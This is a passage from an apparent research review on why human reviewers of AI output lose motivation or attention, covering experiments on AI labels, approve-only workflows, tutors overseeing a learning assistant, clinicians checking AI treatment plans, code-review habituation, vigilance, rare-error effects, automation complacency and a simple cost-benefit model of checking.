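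The label had a more noticeable effect on what people volunteered. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly an eighth. Most of the effect came from the Dutch sample, where the share fell by about 4.5 points. In the American sample it fell by less than one point, and the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between the countries was not statistically significant, so we can't yet conclude that the label affects the Dutch and not Americans.

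Participants rated the slogans slightly lower when they thought an AI had written them, and they trusted the AI considerably less than the marketing professional. If they thought the slogans were worse, they had more reason to offer a better one, so they are unlikely to have kept their ideas to themselves because the AI's slogans seemed good enough. Their reluctance looks more like a loss of motivation than a sensible saving of effort, although some people may not have wanted to help a campaign that used AI.

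This experiment is more relevant than most because participants believed they were reviewing AI output, but whether they offered a slogan doesn't show how closely they checked the ones they were given. None of those slogans contained an error to find, and there is no right answer to how creative a slogan is. The lower ratings don't show closer reading either, since a person can mark everything down without looking at any of it more carefully. Offering a slogan most resembles adding an optional comment to explain a problem, and the theory does predict that reviewers would give up such extras early. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* suggests that even small effects could add up for workers who often see AI output. The effects could also fade as people get used to AI output, and a single short survey can't show which would happen.

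Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found what looks like the opposite effect on effort. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the others learned that ChatGPT had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to read it.

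People rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on an overall index of quality when they believed it came from an AI. Yet they offered almost exactly as much money and time for the ending, and spent about as long reading. Those who had offered at least a minute of work then copied text for one minute, and among them, people given the AI label copied 19.4% more words. Abel and Johnson fixed the time but not the number of words, so they treat the word count as a sign of willing effort.

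Nikolova and colleagues object that this result comes only from people who had chosen to work. The objection has some force, but the two groups were willing to work for about the same time, so the label doesn't seem to have changed how many people chose to work. A more basic problem is that copying out text has little to do with examining the story. The extra words suggest that an AI label doesn't put people off the work that follows, but they don't measure how carefully anyone read.

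In a footnote, Abel and Johnson report a figure that comes closer. The share of participants who correctly remembered which character in the story said a particular line was 6.6 percentage points lower with the AI label, or roughly 79% instead of 86%. The label made almost no difference to reading time, so a supervisor who tracked only time would have missed this. It is a single question about a detail, and the researchers did not set out to study memory, but the result suggests that people may take in less of a text when they believe a machine wrote it.

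### Approving what the AI has made

Changing the label leaves the person's job as it was, but in practice AI changes the job too. People who used to write, draw or decide now correct and approve. This change is most relevant to autonomy, but much of the evidence comes from people who only imagined such a job.

Zhang and Amos (2026) interviewed digital artists and wrote scenarios based on how the artists work. According to Nikolova and colleagues, the scenarios compared making art without AI, instructing an AI to make it, and "mending" (refining or correcting what an AI has made). Across three experiments with 157, 166 and 379 Americans, people thought the work would be less meaningful when AI was involved. Statistically, the difference was explained by their expecting less autonomy and less chance to use their skills. The effect was strongest among people who want work to be rewarding in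 itself, as one would expect if people who are more interested in their work have more interest to lose.

Correcting AI art is close to what many reviewers do, so the result supports the predictions about autonomy and, less directly, competence. But people are not always good at guessing how a job would feel, and reading a description of this one doesn't give them the small satisfaction of finding an error, such as a hand with six fingers.

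Another online experiment, by Sadeghian and colleagues (2024), compared supervising an AI, being advised by it and working alongside it. People found the job more satisfying when they interacted with the AI directly, took part in the decisions and remained accountable for them. Being accountable didn't seem to put them off, at least when they also had a say, but this may not hold for reviewers who must answer for decisions they had no part in.

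In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on the next. On the second day, one group could only confirm or reject what the AI produced, from the first idea to the final edit, and was told not to add ideas. A second group came up with the idea and outline before handing the story over to the AI, and a third worked with the AI throughout.

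The students who could only approve or reject felt less able to achieve what they wanted. They rated the flexibility of the process 5.10 on a seven-point scale on the first day and 4.31 on the second, while the other groups had no comparable drop. They were also less satisfied than the other groups on the second day. In their written reflections they expressed less pride in the story, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". However, when the researchers directly compared the changes between groups, the differences in flexibility and satisfaction were not statistically significant.

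The quality of the stories may indicate how carefully people reviewed them. Readers scored each story out of seven, and the overall score of people who could only approve or reject drafts fell by 0.43 points relative to the group that worked with the AI throughout. Their stories were also less interesting than the ones they had written alone the day before. They could have rejected the dull drafts, so perhaps they had stopped caring about them. But they weren't allowed to suggest anything better, and rejecting a draft helps little if the next one is no better. The experiment can't show whether the stories were worse because people made too little effort or because they had too little control.

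The three groups took about the same time in total, so the students who gave up control did not finish much sooner. Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old, and they expect the results for quality to change with better models. They think the loss of satisfaction may last longer because it reflects a wish to exercise judgment and own the result. A reviewer who enjoys finding mistakes might not miss authorship as much as these students did, since the students had set out to write a story and then watched a machine write it.

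Evidence from people in their normal jobs would be valuable. A well-known 2024 paper reported lower job satisfaction among materials scientists who used AI, but it isn't reliable evidence because MIT disowned it in 2025.

### Easier today, duller afterwards

The results of Lee, Yin, Jia and colleagues (2026) do not neatly fit the expectation that people would dislike approving AI work from the start if it frustrates their needs. In their experiment, 269 professionals in fields such as human resources and communications did two writing tasks like those they do at work. For the first task, one group wrote without AI, one copied and pasted what an AI wrote, and one wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it. Everyone did the second task without AI.

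Compared with writing by hand, copying reduced people's sense that the result was theirs by nearly 20%. It also reduced how meaningful they found the work and their confidence that they could do it without AI, by nearly 10% each. People who drafted first and then used AI were much like those who had no AI. These results fit the theory well, but the people who copied also enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by as much as 29%.

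In Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, Yin attributes the early enjoyment to how little effort people needed to do the task well. When the people who had copied went back to writing for themselves, their enjoyment dropped sharply, and they were 21% less satisfied with the result than people who had written for themselves both times. Their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed lower. A follow-up survey of 270 people about AI use in their real jobs found a similar pattern in tasks other than writing, although a survey can't show that the way they used AI was the cause.

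Enjoyment and a sense of meaning can move in opposite directions, which complicates the idea that motivation simply fades. A reviewer who approves output with little thought may enjoy the first week while finding the work less meaningful, and an employer who asks only whether people like the job would see no reason to worry.

The loss of confidence is the closest these experiments come to testing the competence prediction, but the test is indirect. The professionals became less sure that they could write without AI, which is different from doubting that they could find its mistakes. The two may be connected for reviewers who know what can go wrong because they have done the work themselves. A radiologist who stops writing reports, for example, could gradually lose some of the skill needed to correct them, and Szalma lists the loss of skill among the things that frustrate competence. But nobody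 in these experiments spent hours looking for rare errors without learning whether they had found any. The evidence for that part of the theory still comes from studies of other tasks, such as Deci's finding that praise kept students interested in puzzles.

There is more evidence about what happens when people work without AI after using it. Wu and colleagues published four studies with 3,562 participants in *Scientific Reports* in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for a first task, such as writing a Facebook post, and then did a second without it, while others did both without AI. The AI improved the work. For instance, performance reviews written with it were longer and more analytical.

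According to the researchers' summary, republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by 20% when people moved from an AI-assisted task to one they did alone. Both measures stayed about the same for people who never used AI. The researchers suggest that AI removes the demanding parts of a task, which are often what makes it interesting, and that working alone then seems dull by contrast.

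The contrast between an easy task and a harder one seems to have contributed more to the drop in interest than a loss of autonomy did, though the need for autonomy may still matter. People felt less in control while they were using the AI, and their sense of control came back when they worked alone. Their interest fell then, though on a simple reading of the theory it should have recovered.

Lee and colleagues found that drafting first protected people, but that protection may also have limits. Wu's participants collaborated with the AI, and their interest still fell afterwards. The two teams asked about different feelings and set up the collaboration differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Both measured feelings within a single short session. Goswami and Urminsky's work on rewards showed that interest can dip after a change and soon return, and the drop in Wu's studies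 could be equally brief.

The evidence from Wu and colleagues is indirect for reviewers, because their participants used AI to produce their own work and didn't have to find errors in anyone else's. Participants' interest also dropped after they stopped using AI, whereas a reviewer works with AI output all day. A full-time rater who sees only AI answers may never go from working with AI to working without it, which is the change they studied. Their evidence is more relevant to a developer who writes code with AI all morning and then has to check a difficult change line by line without help, or to a rater who gets AI suggestions for some answers and has to judge the rest alone.

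## What happens to reviewers over weeks and months?

Hour-long experiments can't show whether people get used to checking AI output or get sick of it. Faas and colleagues took the closest look at reviewers' motivation over a longer period, spending three months with the eight statistics tutors who reviewed students' chats with an AI learning assistant.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings without taking part. The researchers held workshops after six weeks and again after twelve, where tutors wrote down what they thought of the reviewing and then compared what they had written. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires, the first before they had heard about the task. In week 9 the researchers changed the reviewing software in response to the first workshop.

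### Five features of a good job

Faas and colleagues sorted the tutors' experiences with a model called SMART, from Parker and Knight (2024), in *The SMART model of work design*. Self-determination theory names the needs that work should meet, while SMART lists features of a job that can meet them:

- **Stimulating:** varied tasks and skills, and problems to solve.
- **Mastery:** a clear role, and feedback from the work itself and from other people.
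- **Autonomous:** a say in decisions, methods and timing.
- **Relational:** support from colleagues, contact with the people who benefit, and work that matters to others.
- **Tolerable:** a manageable load, without conflicting demands or too much strain on home life.

Parker and Knight found support for this grouping in surveys of 1,107 and 709 workers. Among 573 people who answered three times, each feature predicted later job satisfaction, either directly or through something like a sense of meaning. In a smaller sample of 108 employees, some of the features were also associated with better performance ratings from managers. None of this research was about people who check AI output. In an earlier paper, Faas and colleagues had turned the model into twelve considerations for designing review software, and the team tried out some of them with the tutors.

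### What wore the tutors down

Six of the eight tutors described the task as repetitive in the first workshop, and all eight did in the second. They called it tiring, boring and "like a chore". One reported no longer wanting to read the chats. This is the study's closest evidence of perfunctory review, but nobody checked whether the tutor stopped reading.

The tutors also couldn't see what their comments achieved, and they felt cut off from the students, whose names the software hid. Most of them saw helping students as the point of tutoring. One said that reviewing was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Another described commenting on the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", but the tutors brought up the review task less and less in their weekly meetings. They may have lost interest or settled into a routine that needed no discussion.

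The questionnaire answers don't always match what the tutors said. Their ratings of how stimulating the work was showed no clear difference between tutoring and reviewing. The tutors rated whether the task took a lot of thinking, involved problems with no obvious answer and required a variety of skills, all of which can be true of reviewing a long, ambiguous chat even when it is boring.

Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's mastery rating rose, and some tutors gave lower ratings than before. The mastery questions covered whether tutors had clear goals and whether they learned from the task or other people how well they were doing. Practice alone provides neither clear goals nor feedback, so the tutors could have become much better at spotting bad explanations without knowing it or rating their mastery higher. Self-determination theory predicts roughly this for reviewers who get no feedback,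 but it also predicts that their effort would suffer, which the study didn't measure.

Autonomy and workload caused much less trouble. Tutors could decide what to look for and when to review, although some wanted more options than yes or no when judging each chat. The students produced 2,493 interactions over the semester, and the tutors could skip most of them. The tutors generally found the workload manageable but weren't sure the work was worth the effort. So a reviewer can have plenty of freedom and enough time and still find the job tedious, and fewer chats would probably not have helped much.

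### Six changes to the software

The researchers made six changes at once. Five were new features, and the sixth was a revision of the assistant itself.

| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats by criteria such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control and could pick more stimulating chats, but reviewing was still repetitive |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to take difficult chats to colleagues |
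| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own comments | One tutor valued the feedback but wanted it more often and sooner |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat, with a remark, for the others to see | It gave them "a sense of community", and some wanted to include students |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student in a chat | It made their help feel more direct, but students couldn't reply, so it did little for the relationship |
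| AI behaviour change | Used the tutors' earlier comments to make the assistant's explanations shorter and its hints less revealing | Tutors saw more point in reviewing, but wanted their comments to keep having an effect |

Mastery ratings then rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. This is the study's most encouraging result, and it makes sense because the tutors had started getting feedback on their performance. But they used the new software for only about three weeks, no comparison group kept the old version, and all the changes came at once, so the study can't show which change helped or how much of the improvement was due to novelty.

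The results for relatedness are more puzzling. Tutors spoke warmly about sharing chats with each other, yet all but one rated the task's relatedness the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that this contact made tutors notice how little of it the job offered. A simpler explanation may be that tutors were already sharing anonymised chats in private channels, so the new feature partly formalised an existing practice. The questionnaire also asked whether reviewing let them get to know people and whether its results affected others' lives, and a page of odd or funny chats doesn't change either very much.

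The tutors rated the task as slightly less tolerable over the semester, even with the new features. Their own courses were also getting busier, so reviewing may not have caused the drop.

### What better software can't repair

After twelve weeks, all eight tutors still raised doubts about what their comments achieved. The software can show a reviewer that a comment changed the assistant only if somebody uses the comment to change it, which happened once in this course. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact was a fault in how the oversight was set up, which no interface feature could make up for.

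The tutors also had not agreed on how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as the problem in another. Tutors asked for shared guidance, partly because they wanted the result to be fair. Software can display a standard and show reviewers where they disagree, but someone with authority has to set it. Without a standard, nobody can calculate a catch rate, because nobody has decided what counts as an error.

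Making the work more interesting could carry its own risk. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which was one of the few rewards that didn't depend on their comments having an effect. But someone who learns from the assistant what a good explanation looks like may become worse at noticing when its explanations are poor.

The study is strong evidence about how this job felt, but it says little about how well the tutors did it, because it had only eight tutors, no control group and no measure of errors caught. Reviewing was also a small part of the tutors' week, whereas full-time reviewers can't rely on the rest of their job for contact with people or a sense of purpose.

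### When the work used to be one's own

Reviewing was an extra task for the tutors, but for some experts it replaces part of what they trained to do. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients, which clinicians then check and adjust. The study drew on 42 people across a five-site hospital system, including doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who design the treatment plans). The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat with staff 52 times while the staff worked and thought aloud.

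Planning became 15% faster and every official figure looked good, but the researchers saw that a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now stopped after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. No errors followed, and the plans remained acceptable. She said the AI was fast and decent, and that accepting its plan was tempting, which sounds more like convenience than boredom. Experienced staff also looked harder at unusual cases, which would fit with saving effort where they thought it was safe. Some less experienced staff trusted the system even on complex cases, which is harder to defend.

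By month 9, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. A physicist reported that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, even when they weren't perfect. This is a different problem from not caring, since a reviewer who has become worse at spotting errors can look carefully and still miss them. It could also weaken motivation. Participants worried about becoming "AI babysitters", and some had begun to doubt their own judgment when they disagreed with the system.

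Some reviewers stayed interested. One clinician made a plan without the AI every week to stay in practice, and a physicist ran a weekly contest to guess the AI's output, with a free coffee for the winner. After staff raised concerns, the researchers added a record of who had changed a plan, when and why. Clinicians said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to follow it blindly. A physicist called watching the AI make mistakes "a treat" and enjoyed seeing colleagues fix them.

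One doctor said that in one month the team caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI had missed. Some staff were evidently still checking, but we can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many breaches went unnoticed. Staff also used the records to argue successfully against a job cut, so they had a practical reason to find the AI's errors, whether or not they enjoyed it, and perhaps a reason to emphasize the value of their skills to researchers. Ehsan and colleagues present the year as a progression from slight inattention to lost skill and a threatened professional identity. The individual observations are convincing, but the study had no comparison hospital and relied mostly on self-reports.

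Overload can produce similar behaviour in people who care a great deal. *Like drinking from a firehose*, a New Zealand commentary by Tate and Yang, describes experts who check AI-written reports and proposals in organisations. It is based on an industry panel and conversations with organisations, so it is much weaker evidence than either of the long studies. Tate and Yang say that a colleague can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which the expert then spends hours correcting. They estimate that the reviewer's share of the total effort has risen from about 20% to more than 80%, and they report that experts who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

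Tate and Yang also report burnout and high turnover, and warn that the replacements may be junior staff who are more willing to trust the AI and sign quickly. If so, an organisation's scrutiny could decline even if no individual reviewer changes. A study that followed the same reviewers from start to finish would miss this.

### Do they catch fewer errors?

No published study seems to have followed both reviewers' motivation and the share of errors they caught over months. Existing records cover what large numbers of reviewers did, but not how they felt or which errors they missed.

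The largest dataset comes from software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 developers who repeatedly checked code from AI agents in public projects from January to July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each developer's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

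Yu and colleagues think that reviewers most likely got used to approving and inspected less. Reviewers also comment less when they find fewer problems in the code, which weakens the fall in comments as evidence for this. The companies behind the agents updated them during those months, and the researchers did not measure whether the code got better. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which could mean reviewers had a growing backlog.

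*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no steady decline in how varied, technical or actionable the comments were. Their average length also hardly changed. Reviewers who had stopped caring might be expected to write vaguer comments. But someone who reads half the code properly and approves the rest without checking it would leave fewer comments of the same quality, and so would a careful reviewer of improving code.

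Medicine has better data on detection over time, but the data come from doctors examining patients, not people reviewing AI output. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection aid, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of procedures done without the aid. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that relying on AI had made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it, but they didn't measure motivation, and the patients or the season could also have made a difference. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later trial with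 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies, found no significant change in how often doctors detected polyps without AI after a period of using it.

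## What else could make reviewers stop looking?

Developers who approve more AI-written code each month may be losing interest, but they could also be tired, used to finding nothing, or right to trust the code. Psychologists have studied these possibilities for decades, mostly in people who watched radar screens, searched X-ray images or monitored aircraft systems. A reviewer who cares as much as ever could still miss more errors for any of these other reasons. The remedies also differ, because a break won't help someone who has worked out that checking isn't worth the effort.

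### Attention that tires

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank face, one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), detection fell steeply in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Mackworth published this early demonstration of the vigilance decrement in 1948.

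A 30-minute break after the first half hour restored performance fully. Mackworth also tested motivation by having one group wait for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance rose sharply. Shalev calls the message motivating, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the improvement to the interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Another group also watched a second display and were to be on high alert when an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. This made no difference to their performance. Knowing why the signals matter apparently doesn't keep attention from declining, at least when the danger is imaginary.

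The loss may be smaller than is commonly thought. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stayed still, as AI-written text and code do, the loss was small and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

Psychologists still disagree about why people's attention declines during long periods of watching. Overload theories hold that watching uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. Underload theories hold that watching is so monotonous that people get bored and their minds wander. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence for both. Performance declines more when the task is harder or people are short of sleep, but people also do worse on an undemanding task alone than when they have a second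 task, and better when the task is more varied. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* still treats these as the two main explanations, though some newer theories combine them. In one, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against the chance to do something more rewarding, which makes tired attention look much like saving effort.

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, goes further and argues that enforced monitoring creates the decrement. On this view, people are adapting sensibly to poor conditions imposed on them, without any loss of capacity, and the designers are to blame. This is close to self-determination theory's account of autonomy, so tired attention and fading motivation are not entirely rival explanations. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines outside the laboratory, in automated driving and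 military surveillance. But those jobs are imposed too, so this evidence shows that the decrement is real, not that Hancock is wrong about its cause.

People doing real work don't always miss more as they go on. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts chose their own pace and when to take breaks. The share of cancers they found did not change over as many as 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the average reading time fell from about 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, and in one arm of the trial they read the batch in opposite orders.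 Both still sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, so the changes weren't simply due to easier cases coming later.

These experts were raising fewer false alarms and finding just as many cancers, but a supervisor who saw only their reading times and recall rates might have concluded that they were losing concentration.

The experts worked much as many reviewers do, at their own pace and on still images, though they were not reviewing AI output. The decrement is probably more dangerous for someone who has to watch an agent's actions live. It also goes away with rest, so it can't by itself explain a change over months. Based on experience as a subject in many such experiments, Teichner suspected that the decrement and the longer-term change were connected, and thought that motivation fell a little with each session.

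### Errors too rare to expect

Mackworth's signals were rare as well as tedious to wait for, and rarity itself makes people miss more, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task resembling airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

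In the model that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use to interpret their results, people searching for rare targets give up each search sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target, but they are no worse at telling a target from a harmless object. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment that fits this model fairly well. People watched rows of six disks for one slightly larger than the rest. As the share of rows with a larger disk rose from 2% to 36%, correct detections and false alarms both increased.

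When errors are rare, an objection is more likely to be mistaken, so reviewers are partly right to want more evidence before raising one. Ending the search early is harder to defend, because the reviewer may never see the evidence.

The low-prevalence effect doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a better AI. Suppose Wolfe's figures held for AI errors, and a model improved from 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers to 100. Reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors, 30% instead of 16%, but the number they missed would fall from 160 to 30. Scrutiny can also work when problems are rare. Only about 1% of the women in the English study had a cancer that came to light within three years, and screening, with two experts looking at each case, found about 81% of those cancers.

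This effect is hard to isolate in people who review AI output. A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones are likely to be subtler, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of them for either reason. A fair test would vary how often the same errors appear, which researchers could do by planting errors in the review queue. Planted errors are also a possible remedy, since they make errors more common in the queue without making the AI any worse.

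### A system that is usually right

Reviewers can also stop looking because they have come to trust a particular system. Researchers who study pilots were the first to worry about automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less when it has usually been right. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when it failed at a steady rate, and about four fifths when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. People whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of the failures.

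Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for attention, that experts are prone to it too, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. A full-time rater with one answer on the screen should therefore be less at risk than a developer who reviews code between other jobs. In the data on developers, the typical wait for a review more than tripled over the period, so they may well have had many tasks competing for their attention.

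Trust could also explain why the raters in Shi's study accepted more of the model's wrong answers when the model had helped them, but so could a wish to save effort. A complacent reviewer trusts the output and underestimates how many errors get through, while a reviewer who is saving effort knows roughly how many do and accepts them. Asking reviewers to guess the error rate might therefore help researchers tell the two apart.

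### Checking that isn't worth the effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either accept an AI's recommendation or put in effort to find the right answer. The recruiter checks only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Suppose that fraction is 10%. If each recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks them all and gets every decision right. If the chance is 5%, the recruiter accepts them all and gets 5% of the decisions wrong. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter is no more bored or careless.

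To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications came from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others saw AI recommendations and knew roughly how often these were right. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, so the results below cover only the other 32.

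| AI recommendations | How often recruiters followed them | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| About 75% correct | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| About 85% correct | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Over 99% correct | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly better decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the gap was one percentage point and could easily be chance. It was clearer, though still borderline, on a finer measure that took account of how confident the recruiters were. The evidence that recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application is much stronger. But those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, which fits better with the weaker AI making people look harder than with the better one making them less attentive.

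Recruiters' rates of agreement with the AI don't suggest much inattention either. A recruiter who was right 72% of the time and completely ignored the 85%-accurate AI would still agree with it on about 66% of applications, if their mistakes were unrelated. The actual figure was 74%, which is far from blind acceptance. For the 75%-accurate AI, the same calculation gives 61%, but Dell'Acqua found only 53%, so those recruiters seem to have tried to disagree with it.

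Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters given the 85% accurate AI would have done better to follow it every time, because their changes lowered accuracy to 74%. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. More scrutiny can still help, but only if the reviewer can tell a wrong answer from a right one.

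Collins also doubts that the recruiters reacted to the difference between 75% and 85%. The instructions described one AI as performing "well" and the other as performing "very well", and this wording may have mattered more than the numbers. The practice round can't have taught them much, because over eight applications one AI would have made about two mistakes and the other about one. If the wording caused the effect, the experiment is evidence about trust more than about how recruiters weigh the pros and cons of checking.

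Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the 32 applications took only about 10 to 16 minutes on average, depending on the group, and accuracy didn't drop in the second half. Motivation is harder to rule out. A recruiter with a weaker AI has more to contribute and may enjoy the task more as a result, as self-determination theory would predict. Dell'Acqua asked the recruiters whether they had enjoyed the task, but the paper's tables don't include their answers.

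An experiment with illustrators comes closer to separating saving effort from a change in how much people care. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to make two illustrations of scenes from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each and large cash prizes for the best. For the second, 168 of them could use an AI image generator. The researchers recorded the artists at work, took a snapshot every 15 minutes, and had experts rate the snapshots without knowing who had used AI.

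With AI, the average illustration reached 53 points out of 100 in the first 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. The AI illustrations then improved slowly, and by about 60 minutes, another 15 minutes of work brought no measurable gain. Without AI, the illustrations kept improving for about two hours. Artists responded by stopping earlier. With AI, 77% worked for less time than they had on their first illustration, and access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes. For 36% of the artists, the finished work was worse than what they had made by hand, and most of that group had also stopped sooner.

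Despite the paper's title, the artists don't seem to have cared less about quality. They were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and this tendency was about equally strong with and without AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that the artists were just as willing to trade time for quality when they used AI, but got less quality for their time.

Checking AI output may follow a similar curve, although the artists were making pictures rather than looking for errors in them. Reviewers catch the obvious mistakes with a quick look, and as models improve there are fewer of those, so reviewers find less with each extra minute.

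### A simple model of the choice

A small extension of this reasoning makes room for interest. Suppose a reviewer checks an output only if

p × q × V + i > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, q is the chance that checking will find it, V is what finding an error is worth to the reviewer, i is how interesting the checking is in itself, and c is what it costs in time and effort. V can include a bonus, a reputation for being careful, or concern for the person the error would hurt.

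If q = 0.7, V = 20 and c = 1, a reviewer with no interest in checking stops when the error rate falls below 7.1%, since 1 ÷ (0.7 × 20) is about 0.071. A reviewer with i = 0.8 needs only another 0.2 from the expected catch, so they keep checking until the error rate falls below 1.4%. The table gives the interest needed to keep checking at different error rates.

| Error rate | Expected value of a catch (p × q × V) | Interest needed to keep checking |
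|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40 | None |
| 5% | 0.70 | More than 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.28 | More than 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.14 | More than 0.86 |

At an error rate of 10%, both reviewers check everything, so you couldn't tell from their work which one enjoys it. At 2%, only the interested reviewer keeps checking. Interest therefore matters most when errors are rare, and better models make them rarer. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

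Concern for the people affected is a weaker substitute in this model, because p multiplies it. To keep an uninterested reviewer checking at an error rate of 1.4%, V would have to rise fivefold, from 20 to 100. But the model may misdescribe a reviewer who regards checking as a duty. A nurse who has accepted the purpose of bathing patients doesn't estimate before each bath how likely it is to matter. Such a reviewer's internalized motivation acts more like i and holds up when errors are rare.

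Interest may depend on the error rate. The tutor who got "a dopamine hit" from commenting on the assistant's misbehaviour could only get it when the assistant misbehaved. If a reviewer's interest comes from catching mistakes, interest (i) falls along with the error rate (p), and the interested reviewer stops sooner than the model predicts.

Reviewers also have to estimate the error rate from the errors they find. Suppose 9% of outputs contain an error, so that even the reviewer with no interest should check. This reviewer finds 70% of the errors, hears nothing about the rest, and concludes that the error rate is about 6.3%. That is below the stopping point of 7.1%, so the reviewer stops checking. If an update later makes the AI much worse, the reviewer won't notice, because they are no longer looking for errors.

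A reviewer can correctly calculate when checking stops being worthwhile for them and still stop too early for everyone else. A reviewer who loses 20 from an undetected error can sensibly stop checking once the error rate falls to 7.1%. But if a patient or a company loses 500 from the same error, checking is worthwhile down to about 0.3%. The reviewer stops earlier because they get only a small share of the benefit of checking.

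### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true at once. In the model, tired attention raises c or lowers q, rarity lowers p, and complacency lowers the reviewer's estimate of p. But they lead to different predictions about what would bring the catch rate back up. The predictions below are partly inferences from other kinds of work. The pay rise is flat, with no bonus for finding errors.

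| Why reviewers stop looking | After a rest | After a pay rise | After a rise in the error rate | After a restored sense of purpose | After a change of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention tires | Recovers, then falls again | A brief lift at most | Rises somewhat | Little change | Recovers, then falls again |
| Errors are rare | Little change | Little change | Rises | Little change | Rises only if errors are more common there |
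| They trust the AI | Little change | Little change | Rises once they notice failures | Little change while the trust lasts | Rises if they have less to juggle or don't know the new system |
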